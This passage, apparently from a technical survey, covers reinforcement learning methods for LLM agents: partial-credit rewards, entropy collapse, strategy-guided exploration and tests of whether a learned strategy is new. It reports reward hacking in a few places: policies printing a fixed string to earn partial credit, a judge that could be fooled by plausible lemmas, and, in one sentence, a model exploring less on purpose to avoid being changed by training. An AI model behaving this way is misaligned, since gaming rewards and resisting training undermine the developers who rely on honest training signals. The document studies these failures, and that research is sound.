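GRPO learned nothing because only about 0.2% of its rollouts gave any signal, compared with about 95% with point matching. This is good evidence that partial credit can start learning where outcome rewards can't. The comparison with POPE, which puts part of a solution in the prompt, is less fair because Fu and colleagues gave it one-paragraph prefixes, although they had chosen the problems for being solvable with ten-paragraph ones.

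Training with 8,192 tokens instead gave a pass@1 of 3.9% and a pass@8 of 12.5%. The plain count did about as well (4.1% and 11.7%), so the rule about reaching the goal mattered in only one of the two settings. After training on a broader and easier set of problems, point matching scored higher than GRPO on new competition questions from HMMT 2025 (37.9% vs. 35.4%) but lower on those from AIME 2025 (53.5% vs. 56.0%).

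Point matching uses privileged information only to compute the reward. The policy never sees the reference solution, so it can't come to depend on a hint in its prompt. But it could learn to exploit the judge, a separate model that decides which points a rollout has reached. The judge is instructed to check whether each result appears, even if the reasoning behind it is unsound, so an agent could earn credit by stating a plausible lemma. The researchers have not yet tried the method on software agents, where programs could check some of the points directly.

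### Counting the tests that pass

In software tasks, the fraction of tests that pass is a ready-made measure of progress. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared using this fraction as the reward with using a pass-or-fail reward on short programming problems. They tested four combinations of three models and two training algorithms, with 16 rollouts per problem.

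With GRPO and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, partial credit sped up early progress, but the final scores were almost equal, at 40.9% with partial credit and 40.6% without. Partial credit lowered pass@16 by 1.7 to 2.3 points in all four combinations. It also did little to widen the set of problems that the 7-billion-parameter model could solve. Of the training problems, both GRPO runs solved 2,650, neither solved 774, and each solved about 50 that the other missed.

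The partial scores were varied enough to learn from. Among groups with any difference in reward, 77.5% contained at least three different scores. Li and colleagues blame the direction of the updates. A brute-force program can pass most of the tests, while a nearly correct one may fail many. When no rollout passes every test, the updates from partial solutions point in different directions and tend to cancel out. Giving harder tests more weight didn't reliably help in Li and colleagues' experiments, and neither did switching to pass-or-fail rewards after the first third of training. *Beyond Binary* (2026) develops the weighting idea further.

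A cruder form of partial credit was clearly harmful. In *Agnostics* (2025), a program earned 0.2 if it ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. Models learned to ignore the problem and print a fixed string such as "0", and they passed all the tests less often than a comparison model trained without the partial reward. During training, the reward from partial credit rose faster than the reward from full credit, so it's worth plotting the two separately.

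Partial credit can mislead even when every test is sensible, as the scheduling repair shows. Suppose there are ten tests and the agent tries two approaches equally often. One adds an hour wherever the program displays an appointment. This passes nine tests but can never pass the tenth, which involves a second time zone. The other rewrites the shared time function, which passes all ten tests 5% of the time and otherwise breaks enough to pass only four.

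In a group of eight rollouts, with four of each approach, all four rewrites fail 81% of the time. Because the patch can't succeed, every rollout in such a group gets the same pass-or-fail reward, which gives no training signal. Partial credit gives each patch 0.9 and each rewrite 0.4, which normalize to advantages of +1 and −1, so training moves the policy toward the patch.

Even if one of the four rewrites passes everything, partial credit still favors the patches overall. The successful rewrite gets an advantage of +1.08, but each of the three failed rewrites gets −1.28, and each patch gets +0.69. Under a pass-or-fail reward, the successful rewrite gets +2.65 and every other rollout gets −0.38, which favors the rewrite. Partial credit starts to favor the rewrite on average only when it succeeds more than 83% of the time. It may be too late to switch rewards once training has made rewrites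 rare. If their share has fallen to one rollout in a thousand, a success appears once in 20,000 rollouts.

The optimality proof for point matching also applies to this misleading reward. A program earns the maximum only by passing every test, so if some policy always does that, the best policies are the same as under pass-or-fail. But the proof only describes the best policies, and training can get stuck before reaching one. The choice of points protects point matching from this. If the points come from a working repair, one of them will be the rewritten time function, and the patch never gets credit for it.

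### Judging steps, and looking back from the result

A language model can judge each step without a reference solution, even in failed rollouts, but correct steps don't always bring the agent closer to a solution. For example, an agent can list true facts about a program's time zones for 20 turns without getting closer to a repair. In the word-problem experiment, Fu and colleagues rewarded segments that a Gemini model judged logically consistent. The trained model solved 32.9% of 8-operation problems, compared with 68.4% for outcome rewards alone. The judge was given each segment without the ones before it, which may have made it less accurate.

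Zhang treats scores from judges and learned step-scoring models as proxies until someone calibrates them. One way to calibrate them is to restore the state before a step, try a different action, and compare how the rollouts end. Fu and colleagues checked their point-matching judge in a related way, giving the policy longer and longer parts of a reference solution and comparing its success rate with the judge's point counts. Using this comparison to tune the judge's prompt raised the rank correlation from 0.77 to 0.86.

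Hindsight credit assignment looks back from a known result and asks which actions contributed to it. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call their version HCAPO. It puts the successful outcome into the model's prompt and measures how probable each earlier action now looks. The action's credit is

credit = (its probability in hindsight / the rollout's average) × final reward

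HCAPO limits how large or small the ratio can get and adds this signal to the usual GRPO advantage. With a 7-billion-parameter model, success on the household tasks of ALFWorld rose from 77.6% with GRPO to 91.4%, while scoring the actions took only 8.3% of training time. But each action's credit is multiplied by the final reward, which is 0 in a failed rollout. Every action in that rollout therefore gets zero credit, and the model learns nothing from a group in which all rollouts fail.

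*From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, July 2026) goes slightly further with a hindsight method. It converts each action and its situation into a list of numbers, so that actions with similar meanings get similar numbers, and gives higher scores to actions that resemble those in successful rollouts. On the crafting game TextCraft, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 93%, compared with 87% with GRPO.

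One version of the method compares actions with a set of successes that Jiang and colleagues collected from the initial policy before training, so it can score steps even when every current rollout fails. However, the initial policy must already succeed sometimes to provide this set. An approach unlike any of these successes gets little credit, so the method extends known successes to more situations but doesn't supply new approaches.

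### Denser rewards or more rollouts

Researchers disagree about whether long tasks need denser rewards. Wu and colleagues conclude from their travel-planning experiments that outcome rewards alone are insufficient, because some form of partial credit gave the best result at every model size. But the best partial credit beat the pass-or-fail reward by only 1.1 to 3.3 points, and every model could already complete some tasks after imitation training. Pu and colleagues reached the top of the AppWorld leaderboard with a pass-or-fail reward and 32 rollouts per task. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) reports that denser rewards can lower the success rate in classical reinforcement learning.

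The near-zero results for point matching and the theoretical advantage of process rewards described earlier support partial credit instead. The evidence on the two sides mostly comes from different success rates. For the 50-step repair at 90% success per step, the earlier estimate was about 312 rollouts per group for an 80% chance of a usable signal, which takes about 80 environment-hours at the average rollout time in *LEGO-RL*. This is a lot for one task, but a large budget can cover it, and a pass-or-fail reward carries no risk of rewarding a dead end. At one success in a million, the same chance would take 1.6 million rollouts and about 410,000 environment-hours. Adding rollouts is impractical at that rate, so the policy needs partial credit or one of the other forms of help.

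Partial credit works at such low success rates only if the policy sometimes reaches the early points and those points lie on a route to a full solution. A reference solution is the most dependable source of such points. Where none exists, the results of Prakash and Buvanesh favor adding easier versions of the task over scoring steps. They didn't test rewards based on a reference solution, so their work isn't evidence against them.

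## Keeping the search from narrowing during training

Demonstrations, hints and partial credit can help a policy find its first successes. Training then makes whatever worked more common and everything else rarer. If this goes too far, the policy's rollouts become nearly alike and it stops finding anything new, a failure called entropy collapse.

### How a run loses variety

Suppose an agent has two ways to fix scheduling bugs. In 90% of rollouts it patches the place where the error appears, and in 10% it traces the error to its source. On most training tasks, patching works 40% of the time, while tracing works only 20% of the time because the agent is still bad at it. Training therefore favors patching, even if tracing would succeed 95% of the time with practice.

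If tracing falls to 0.1% of rollouts, the success rate on a task that only tracing can solve drops from 2% to 0.02%. With groups of eight, the task's signal coverage falls from 15% to 0.16%. If patching meanwhile improves to a 98% success rate on the other tasks, 85% of their groups contain only successes. Few groups from either set of tasks then contain both successes and failures, so learning nearly stops.

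Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(token) × log p(token)

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. Trainers usually track the average entropy over all the tokens the model writes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the training log of a search agent whose average entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as the agent stopped exploring.

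Tai and colleagues point out that small drops in the randomness of an agent's choices matter more on long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 points at which the agent could change course. If it takes its usual option 95% of the time at each point, 36% of its rollouts follow the usual course throughout. If it takes that option 99% of the time, the share rises to 82%.

Researchers disagree about why the search narrows. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists clipping, the model's architecture and the dynamics of training as proposed causes, and adds another, variance that accumulates over a long run. If clipping limits increases to 20% per update, for example, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to about 1.2%, while one at 80% can rise to 96%.

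### Repetition in multi-turn agents

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on simple games and WebShop. In the games, training with either PPO or GRPO often brought early gains and then collapsed. The researchers call this the Echo Trap because the model keeps repeating reasoning that earned a reward earlier.

In one game, the model chooses between two options named Dragon and Phoenix. Phoenix always gives a reward of 0.15, while Dragon gives 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. Before training, the model's reasoning included varied guesses about what the names implied. After 150 steps, it wrote almost the same sentence every time, choosing Dragon without giving a reason. Dragon is riskier but has a higher average reward, so the model had become repetitive without becoming cautious. Its reasoning shrank from 66 tokens to 18 over 200 steps.

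The spread of rewards within groups sometimes fell before the average reward did, which gave early warning of a collapse. In a PPO run on Frozen Lake, a game of crossing slippery ice, the spread dropped sharply at step 40 and the average reward collapsed at step 90. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, both fell near step 10, which left no time to react. Runs were unlikely to recover once the size of the updates began to spike.

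To prevent collapse, Wang and colleagues trained only on the tasks with the widest spread of rewards. On Frozen Lake, keeping 75% of the rollouts delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. They also got better results by removing the penalty for drifting from the base model, whereas CANOPY's outputs narrowed without its anchor. Raising the upper clipping limit also helped in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but Szot and colleagues found it harmful in all their environments.

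Even when training was stable, the model didn't find the missing solutions. With the improved method, it solved about 20% of Sokoban puzzles, compared with 74.6% for a model that imitated solutions from a search algorithm.

### Variety that ignores the task

A policy can also keep its entropy high while its reasoning stops responding to the task. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. An agent might sometimes start with the logs and sometimes with the tests, but in the same proportions for every bug. If X is the task and Z the reasoning, the total variety splits into two parts:

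H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

The last term is the variety among attempts at one task, which entropy monitoring tracks. The mutual information, I(X; Z), measures how much the reasoning depends on the task.

One way to estimate how much a piece of reasoning depends on its prompt is to compute the probability the model assigns to it after each prompt in the batch. If the reasoning fits its task, the probability should usually be highest after its own prompt. With 64 prompts, template reasoning that ignores the prompt would match the right one 1.6% of the time. Across runs, a measure of this kind had a correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy measures.

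*RAGEN-2* traces the problem to groups with little spread in reward. These groups provide almost no information about the task, but the drift penalty and any entropy bonus still apply to them and push all reasoning in the same way. In a Sokoban test, four runs each trained on one quarter of the tasks, sorted by reward spread. The run with the widest spread reached 21.1% success and the one with the narrowest reached 11.0%, although their entropies were similar (2.02 and 1.87).

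Dropping groups of rollouts whose rewards varied little raised PPO's success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%, but lowered GRPO's success rate on Frozen Lake by 3 points. The filter also can't help with tasks on which every rollout fails, because it discards those tasks.

### Early commitment and swings in entropy

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EPO*, argue that the main danger for multi-turn agents is unstable entropy rather than a steady fall in entropy. When they encouraged more randomness in early turns than in later ones, the agents locked into poor strategies and did worse than with equal encouragement throughout, even though an agent's first turns shape everything that follows. The same parameters produce every turn, so a change aimed at late turns also affects early ones.

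*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) proposes a mechanism for the swings in entropy. As rollouts become more alike, penalizing a failed one also lowers the probability of successful ones that resemble it. Probability then spreads to other outputs, and entropy rises sharply. The more varied rollouts interfere with one another less, so the policy stabilizes and the cycle repeats. In one WebShop run with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward fell to zero after such a spike in entropy and training failed.

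### Warning signs during a run

Diagnosing a narrowing search takes more than one measurement. The table lists common readings. They are easiest to interpret on a fixed set of tasks, because a changing curriculum can shift all of them.

| Measurement | Reading | Likely meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy | Falls gradually while reward rises | Normal learning |
| Entropy | Keeps falling while reward is flat | Collapse |
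| Entropy | Jumps or swings widely | Unstable updates |
| Share of mixed groups | Falls because most groups succeed | Tasks are now too easy |
| Share of mixed groups | Falls because more groups fail | The policy is losing approaches it needs |
| Distinct strategies per task | Fall while entropy holds steady | Different wording for the same approach |
| pass@1 and pass@k at large k | The first rises and the second falls | More reliable, but on fewer tasks |
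| Rollout length | Shrinks while reward is flat or falling | Formulaic reasoning, or too tight a limit |

Some loss of entropy is healthy. *BODHI* (2026) found that models trained with reinforcement learning explored mazes less, partly because they made fewer invalid moves, but they explored less among the valid moves too. A model might also explore less on purpose, for example to keep training from changing its behavior.

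Pass@k at large k is the most direct check, but it takes many rollouts. At the average rollout time in *LEGO-RL*, 256 attempts at each of 50 tasks would take about 3,260 environment-hours, the same as 25 training updates in that setup, so the check is practical only at a few checkpoints.

Tai and colleagues intervene only when entropy keeps falling and reward has leveled off. They return to the last checkpoint before the collapse, then resume training with a lower learning rate and a stronger entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability more widely. They avoid using a stronger bonus from the start because it can interfere with learning from new successes. Their score after resuming also reflects a longer turn limit, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the rollback.

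### Different tokens, same strategy

The phone agent from the first section shows why token entropy can mislead. If the agent is equally likely to tap any of 100 points on one button, the entropy of that choice is log 100, or about 4.6. An even choice between two buttons has an entropy of only 0.69, yet it lets the agent explore two outcomes instead of one.

In an example from Szot and colleagues, the agent had to create a note with a name ending in ".txt" in an app that defaulted to ".md", so it needed to open a menu of file types. Ordinary sampling produced taps at slightly different points on the same part of the screen, and none of the 16 samples opened the menu.

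Measuring variety over whole rollouts only partly solves the problem. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) notes that wrong solutions vastly outnumber right ones, so a policy can raise its entropy by producing a wider variety of wrong ones.

Comparing meanings is more informative. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) converts each response y into a list of numbers, e(y), that represents its meaning, and averages the distance over all pairs in a group of G:

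D = 2 / (G(G − 1)) × Σ [1 − cos(e(y_i), e(y_j))]

The sum covers each pair once, and cos is close to 1 when two responses have similar meanings. A language model can instead count the distinct strategies. By that measure, *LaDi-RL* (2026) reports that 29% of a base model's solutions were distinct, compared with 18% to 22% after training with methods that explore token by token. For programs, Szot and colleagues count the different sets of tests that the programs fail, which ignores changes in wording.

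### Writing a strategy before each action

Szot and colleagues built their method, Strategy-Guided Exploration (SGE), to vary the plan instead of the individual tokens. It changes how the agent generates rollouts in three ways:

1. Before each action, the model writes a short strategy describing what to do next, and then acts on it.
2. It samples the strategy at a high temperature and everything else at a lower one. For coding, these were 1.2 and 0.7.
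3. About a quarter of the time, the prompt includes the strategies from a failed attempt at the same task. The model has to critique them and write a different one. Less often in most environments, it sees a successful strategy to build on.

The rest of the training is GRPO with a final reward. SGE needs no reference solution or stronger model, and the agent doesn't see earlier attempts when tested.

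The separate temperatures let the agent consider unusual plans without making mistakes when carrying them out. On the phone, a high temperature throughout can make a tap miss its button. In the untrained coding model, mixed temperatures lowered pass@1 but raised pass@16, which is a good tradeoff for exploration.

To see which parts mattered, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 144 coding problems that a smaller model had failed to solve in all 256 attempts. Using a single temperature for everything, whether high or low, hurt performance. Removing the failed strategies hurt it more than removing the successful ones. Asking the model for a strategy did little by itself, and plain GRPO also included this request. SGE also depends on the model's ability to devise useful plans. A 600-million-parameter model stayed close to zero success with or without SGE.

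The main coding experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 606 hard problems. The agent wrote a program, saw any errors or failed tests, and had one chance to correct it. The base model solved 69% of the problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. With one attempt per problem, the model solved 73% after training with SGE and 64% after training with the best comparison method.

### What the coding result shows

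A policy that averages 73% with one attempt must be able to solve at least 73% of the problems. SGE therefore solved at least about 24 problems (4% of the total) that the base model failed in all 2,048 attempts. The base model's success rate on each of these was probably below 0.15%. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison with four or eight attempts.

But the model had trained on these problems. At 1,024 rollouts per update, 1,000 updates give each problem about 1,700 attempts, so the policy could have memorized some solutions once it found them. The base model's 2,048 attempts were also independent, whereas SGE could learn from earlier attempts and which tests they failed. Giving the base model the same record of failures would show how much of the gain came from better search and how much from training.

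Results on unseen tasks, in percent with one attempt each, argue against memorization as the whole explanation.

| Environment | Base model | GRPO | SGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 13.5 | 22.0 | 29.2 |
| Phone control | 16.7 | 21.9 | 36.7 |
| Household tasks | 42.6 | 46.0 | 60.8 |
| AppWorld, easy tasks | 47.8 | 49.3 | 66.6 |

These figures show that the training generalized, but not that it expanded the capability boundary on new tasks. The coding episodes had only two steps and the other environments took tens of steps at most, so SGE remains untested on anything as long as the 50-step repair.

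### Controlling entropy or replaying successes

EPO is meant to keep the policy's randomness steady. It gives a bonus for entropy and penalizes tokens whose entropy is too far above or below the average from earlier training steps. The table shows the average success rate, in percent, on familiar kinds of task after training had settled.

| Algorithm and benchmark | Without EPO | With EPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
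| PPO, ScienceWorld | 38.4 | 96.8 |
| GRPO, ScienceWorld | 81.6 | 83.8 |
| PPO, ALFWorld | 72.3 | 73.4 |
| GRPO, ALFWorld | 63.3 | 75.8 |

The largest gain came from stabilizing a PPO run on a benchmark where plain GRPO already did well, so it's better evidence that the method stabilizes training than that it widens exploration. On ALFWorld, PPO's best results across runs averaged 95.8% without EPO and 85.4% with it. When Xu and colleagues kept the bonus but removed the penalty for swings, success on ScienceWorld leveled off at 50% to 60%, compared with 80% to 100% for the full method. In *DyJR* (2026), a bonus alone left GRPO's average accuracy almost unchanged, at 29.7% versus 29.8% without it, while keeping the policy close to its recent successful rollouts raised accuracy to 34.1%.

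SPEAR, introduced in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (Qin, Tan and colleagues, 2026), also stores the agent's better rollouts and trains on them again alongside new ones. It raised GRPO's success rate by up to 16.1 points on ALFWorld and 20.7 points on WebShop. Over a stronger version of GRPO, the gains were up to 8.6 and 13.9 points.

Simple replay can cause the collapse it is meant to prevent, because the first successes usually come from easy problems and resemble one another. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* reports that when these successes were replayed at full strength from the start, entropy fell to near zero and accuracy on AIME 2025 stopped improving. Its method therefore increases the weight of replay gradually, for example over the first 200 updates. It also leaves out some of the tokens for which probability and advantage are both highest, to keep the policy from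 becoming overconfident.

Early in training, SPEAR adds a small reward for each tool call. Without it, a model learning to solve mathematics problems with code made so many coding errors that it stopped using the tool. When the reward stayed at full strength, the model called the tool so often that it ran out of room to answer, so SPEAR phases out the reward.

Replay is most useful for rare successes. If the 50-step repair needs an idea that succeeds once in 1,600 rollouts, storing that success lets it contribute to many updates instead of one. However, SPEAR subtracts the median of recent group averages from each stored reward. With rewards of 1 for success and −1 for failure, a stored success counts for 1.6 when the typical group succeeds 20% of the time, but only 0.2 when it succeeds 90% of the time. Because the median covers all recent tasks, the rare repair loses weight as the agent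 masters easier ones, even if the agent still can't do the repair reliably.

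## Testing whether a learned strategy is new

After training with SGE, a model solved more coding problems with one attempt per problem than its base model had solved with 2,048 attempts per problem. But scores alone don't show what the model learned. People call an agent's behavior new in three situations, and each needs different evidence.

The agent may only have become more reliable. A base model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the 50-step repair about five times in 1,000 attempts. If training raises that to 500 times, the agent is doing what it could already do, but more often. A higher pass@1 on tasks that the base model also solves given enough attempts is evidence of this.

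The agent may instead have learned a new combination, joining steps that the base model can perform into a sequence that it practically never produces. The earlier 20-step strategy, with even odds at each step, would be an example once training had made it reliable. To show that a combination is new, a researcher has to test that the base model succeeds at the separate steps but fails at the whole task over a large, stated number of attempts. The researcher also has to confirm from the trained agent's trajectories that it joins those steps, since it might have found a shortcut.

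The strongest claim is that the agent learned a new step, one that the base model doesn't take even when the earlier steps are already done. A researcher can test this directly by restoring the environment to the point just before the step and sampling the base model from there. If the step never appears, the claim holds only for the prompts and number of attempts tested. The researcher must also rule out that a demonstration, a hint or a teacher supplied the step during training.

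### Varying attempts and rounds together

The survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes the capability boundaries of base models as "largely unbreached". *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for agents that use tools. Its measure, PASS@(k, T), is pass@k calculated separately for each limit T on the number of interaction rounds per attempt. T matters because extra attempts can't always replace extra rounds. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent may first have to search for the director's name.

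Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 200 questions from HotPotQA, a benchmark whose questions draw on two paragraphs. Half were comparison questions, which need two independent searches, and half were bridge questions, where the first result supplies the subject of the second search. The only tool was a search that returned one paragraph out of ten, eight of which were distractors. They trained one copy with GRPO for 1,000 steps and another to imitate one expert trajectory for each question. Mathematics problems, which neither copy trained on, served as a control.

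The table shows how many of 100 test questions each model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Models could search up to five times per attempt, except on the mathematics problems, where they could not search.

| Test questions | Base model | Imitation | GRPO | Gained by GRPO | Lost by GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
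| Bridge | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

The last two columns compare the GRPO-trained model with the base model. The GRPO-trained model solved nine bridge questions that the imitating model missed, and missed one that the imitating model solved.

On bridge questions, the base model scored slightly higher than the GRPO agent with one attempt (36.3% against 33.5%). The two were level at around four attempts, and the GRPO agent led by 4 points at 64. Yue and colleagues had found the reverse pattern on mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that, on tasks that require sequential searches, reinforcement learning expanded the range of questions the model could answer, while imitation shrank it.

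Their analysis of how the agent changed supports a more modest claim of novelty. The agent's search queries were fairly predictable under the base model, with a perplexity of 2.07, and the reasoning around them was less so, at 3.08. On the five bridge questions that GRPO gained, the base model usually retrieved the paragraph with the linking name but didn't use it to make the right second search. The researchers also gave each model the search results that the other had collected, but the four combinations produced only 10 to 12 correct answers each, too few to separate better searching from better reasoning. They conclude that training reweighted strategies the base model already had, favoring those that more often led to a correct answer. The agent could have become more reliable or combined existing steps in a new way, but this isn't evidence that it learned a new step.

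### What the counts support

A gain of five questions and a loss of one could easily be due to chance. If training had no effect, each question whose result changed would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Under an exact sign test, the probability of a split at least as uneven as five to one, in either direction, is then 2 × (1 + 6) / 2^6, or about 0.22.

The comparison questions produced the same split of five gains and one loss, although Zhai and colleagues call one result a small expansion and the other a substantial one. Together, the two sets have ten gains and two losses, with a p-value of about 0.04. This is some evidence that training on search questions widened the range of questions solved, but there is no evidence that the effect is specific to sequential searches.

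Most of the bridge questions didn't strictly require a sequence of searches either. With only one search per attempt, the base model solved 67 of them within 64 attempts, perhaps because a lucky query found the second paragraph directly or because the model could give part of the answer without searching.

Other results show that a 4-point lead is fragile. The GRPO agent solved 80, 78 and 81 bridge questions with limits of two, three and five rounds, respectively. A checkpoint from 150 steps before the end of training solved 78, one more than the base model. The trained agent's searches were also somewhat more varied than the base model's, averaging 45.5 different query sequences per question compared with 40.1. Sampling the base model at a higher temperature might produce the same pattern of fewer successes with one attempt and more with 64. Zhai and colleagues list testing other temperatures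 among the most urgent remaining checks.

The nine-to-one result against imitation is stronger, with a p-value of about 0.02. It suggests that GRPO preserved more of the model's range than this form of imitation did. The imitating model had seen only one trajectory per question, all built from a few templates, and its variety fell to 14.7 query sequences. It lost seven questions relative to the base model and gained three, a difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.34). In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu and colleagues found the opposite with a much larger and more varied set of worked mathematics solutions. Imitation maintained or widened coverage on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning narrowed it on four.

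### Tasks that start near zero

Experiments on invented tasks can control what the base model knows, which makes new combinations easier to identify. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 25 functions that transform text, such as one that removes vowels. The functions had meaningless names, so the model could not guess from the names what they did. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model on problems that applied two functions in a row, and tested it on functions left out of that stage.

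Accuracy on chains of three functions rose from about 5% to 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%. Training on single functions left both near zero. On chains of five, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024, so extra attempts did not close the gap. (*h1* reported a similar lead at high pass@k on chained arithmetic problems.) Before this stage, the model ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers to three-function problems. Afterwards it never did, and most of the remaining errors came from applying a single function wrongly.

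This is good evidence of a new combination, but the first stage trained the model only on single functions, which may have taught it to ignore nesting that the original Llama would have handled. Reinforcement learning could then have restored part of an old ability. However, the skill also carried over to the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown improved from 17% to 35% on three-number puzzles after practicing only text functions, while a model without those basics failed completely. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) likewise reports that reinforcement learning combined skills only when the model had learned the separate skills first.

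In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) got a different result. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve arithmetic problems by working forward from the start or backward from the result. A model that knew both methods learned to choose the right one, and its accuracy on longer problems rose from 47.0% to 95.7%. When a model knew only the forward method, it never discovered the other, and it scored 10.7% on problems suited to working backward before reinforcement learning and 11.0% after. The model also learned to chain three to five problems together only if it had first imitated examples with two.

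Krishnamurthy and colleagues say that their chaining result is in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues. Exploration may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues started with two-function problems, which their model sometimes solved, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three or more, where successes may have been too rare to learn from.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used programming problems in a language written for the experiment and based on a puzzle game about sorting robots. In one family of problems, the program had to accept only robots carrying a given pattern of colors. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each, which puts its average success rate below about 0.02%. Training with only a pass-or-fail reward did not work. When training started with partial credit for each test a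 program passed and then switched to pass-or-fail, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then jumped to nearly 100%.

Those 450 steps contained about 346,000 rollouts, so even a success rate of 0.01% would have produced about 35 successes. Training had far more chances to find a solution than the 128 attempts per problem used to test the base model. The prompt also explained every component of the language, so the result looks more like a new combination of known components than a new step. The same recipe failed on a harder family of problems, where no program ever passed every test.

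Results also vary with the kind of combination. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls, and it solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two features it had practiced separately. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that called for a qualitatively different solution. In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on two separate skills usually failed when a problem needed both. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examined the structure of Countdown solutions as well as their scores. The models reused familiar parts in arrangements absent from training, but learned shallow, balanced arrangements before deep, lopsided ones.

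In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) look most closely at how a combination forms. They trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a single target letter. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time exceeded the 256-token limit. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each. Afterward, it solved problems at that level within 16 attempts.

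The researchers knew every rule, so they could check each step. Early in training, the model mostly applied one rule at a time, but later it merged rules into single steps. For example, given one rule that turns "ae" into "c" and another that turns "bc" into "a", it learned to turn "bae" into "a" directly. Merging developed reliably only when the pretraining data contained long runs of consecutive reductions. It hardly developed when the data contained about as many reductions but they were scattered.

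The experiment also suggests why fine-tuning a model on its own successes worked much less well, both here and for Yuan and colleagues. GRPO strengthens a rewrite according to

share of successes that contain it − share of failures that contain it

An invalid rewrite that appears in a lucky success usually appears in many failures too, so GRPO makes it less likely, while fine-tuning only on successes trains the model to repeat it.

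### Training for much longer

ProRL, which had mixed results on coverage, tests whether ordinary training runs stop too soon to find new solutions. It extends GRPO with measures to keep exploration going, including a penalty for drifting from a reference model, periodic resets of that reference model, and a filter that drops groups of attempts with identical rewards. ProRL argues that such training can reach solutions that the base model doesn't find even with extensive sampling.

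Results from the released models support this for some tasks but not overall. Wu and colleagues found that the first version no longer solved 163 questions that its base model had solved, and gained only 36 that the base model had not. The second version also lost far more questions than it gained, and 39 of its 48 gains were outside mathematics. On a puzzle about counting legs, the first version scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% and the base model scored 40%.

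Coverage can also rise and then fall during training. Wu and colleagues found that coverage of AIME 2025 and Minerva exceeded its starting level at intermediate checkpoints but ended below it. A claim based on the best checkpoint may therefore not hold for the final one. None of these counts shows whether the model needed a new step to solve a question it couldn't solve before. Finding out would require reading the solutions and testing the base model on their parts.

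### A procedure for judging a claim

Someone assessing a claim that training produced a new strategy can work through the following checks.

1. Decide whether the claim is about reliability, a new combination or a new step, and state the number of attempts behind any "never".
2. Give both models the same attempts, turns, tokens and tools. Then raise each limit for the base model to see whether the gap closes.
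3. Give the base model a fair chance, with clear instructions, examples of the answer format and a well-chosen temperature. If a sentence describing the strategy is enough for it to succeed, it already had the steps.
4. Test on tasks absent from training, including some that a memorized solution wouldn't fit.
5. Read the trajectories for the gained tasks next to the base model's nearest failures, find the point where they part, and sample the base model from there.
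6. Search the environment and training data for leaked solutions, and try to pass the checker with a wrong answer.
7. Report losses along with gains, an exact test or confidence interval, and results from several training runs. Choose the checkpoint before looking at the test set.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen3-4B, training it to simplify logic circuits. Initial fine-tuning taught the model to remove one gate (a single logical operation) at a time, and GRPO then rewarded correct final answers. Most test circuits were too large to simplify one gate at a time within 128 tokens, and the starting model rarely solved these even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, the model solved some of them by removing several gates in one step. With 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four rising levels of difficulty. The researchers conclude that training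 built operations that the starting model practically never produced.

Several checks support the claim. The comparison gave the starting model 64 times as many attempts. The test circuits were absent from training, and the variable names changed every time, so the model couldn't reuse a memorized string. An exact logic checker examined every step and found that no success relied on an invalid step.

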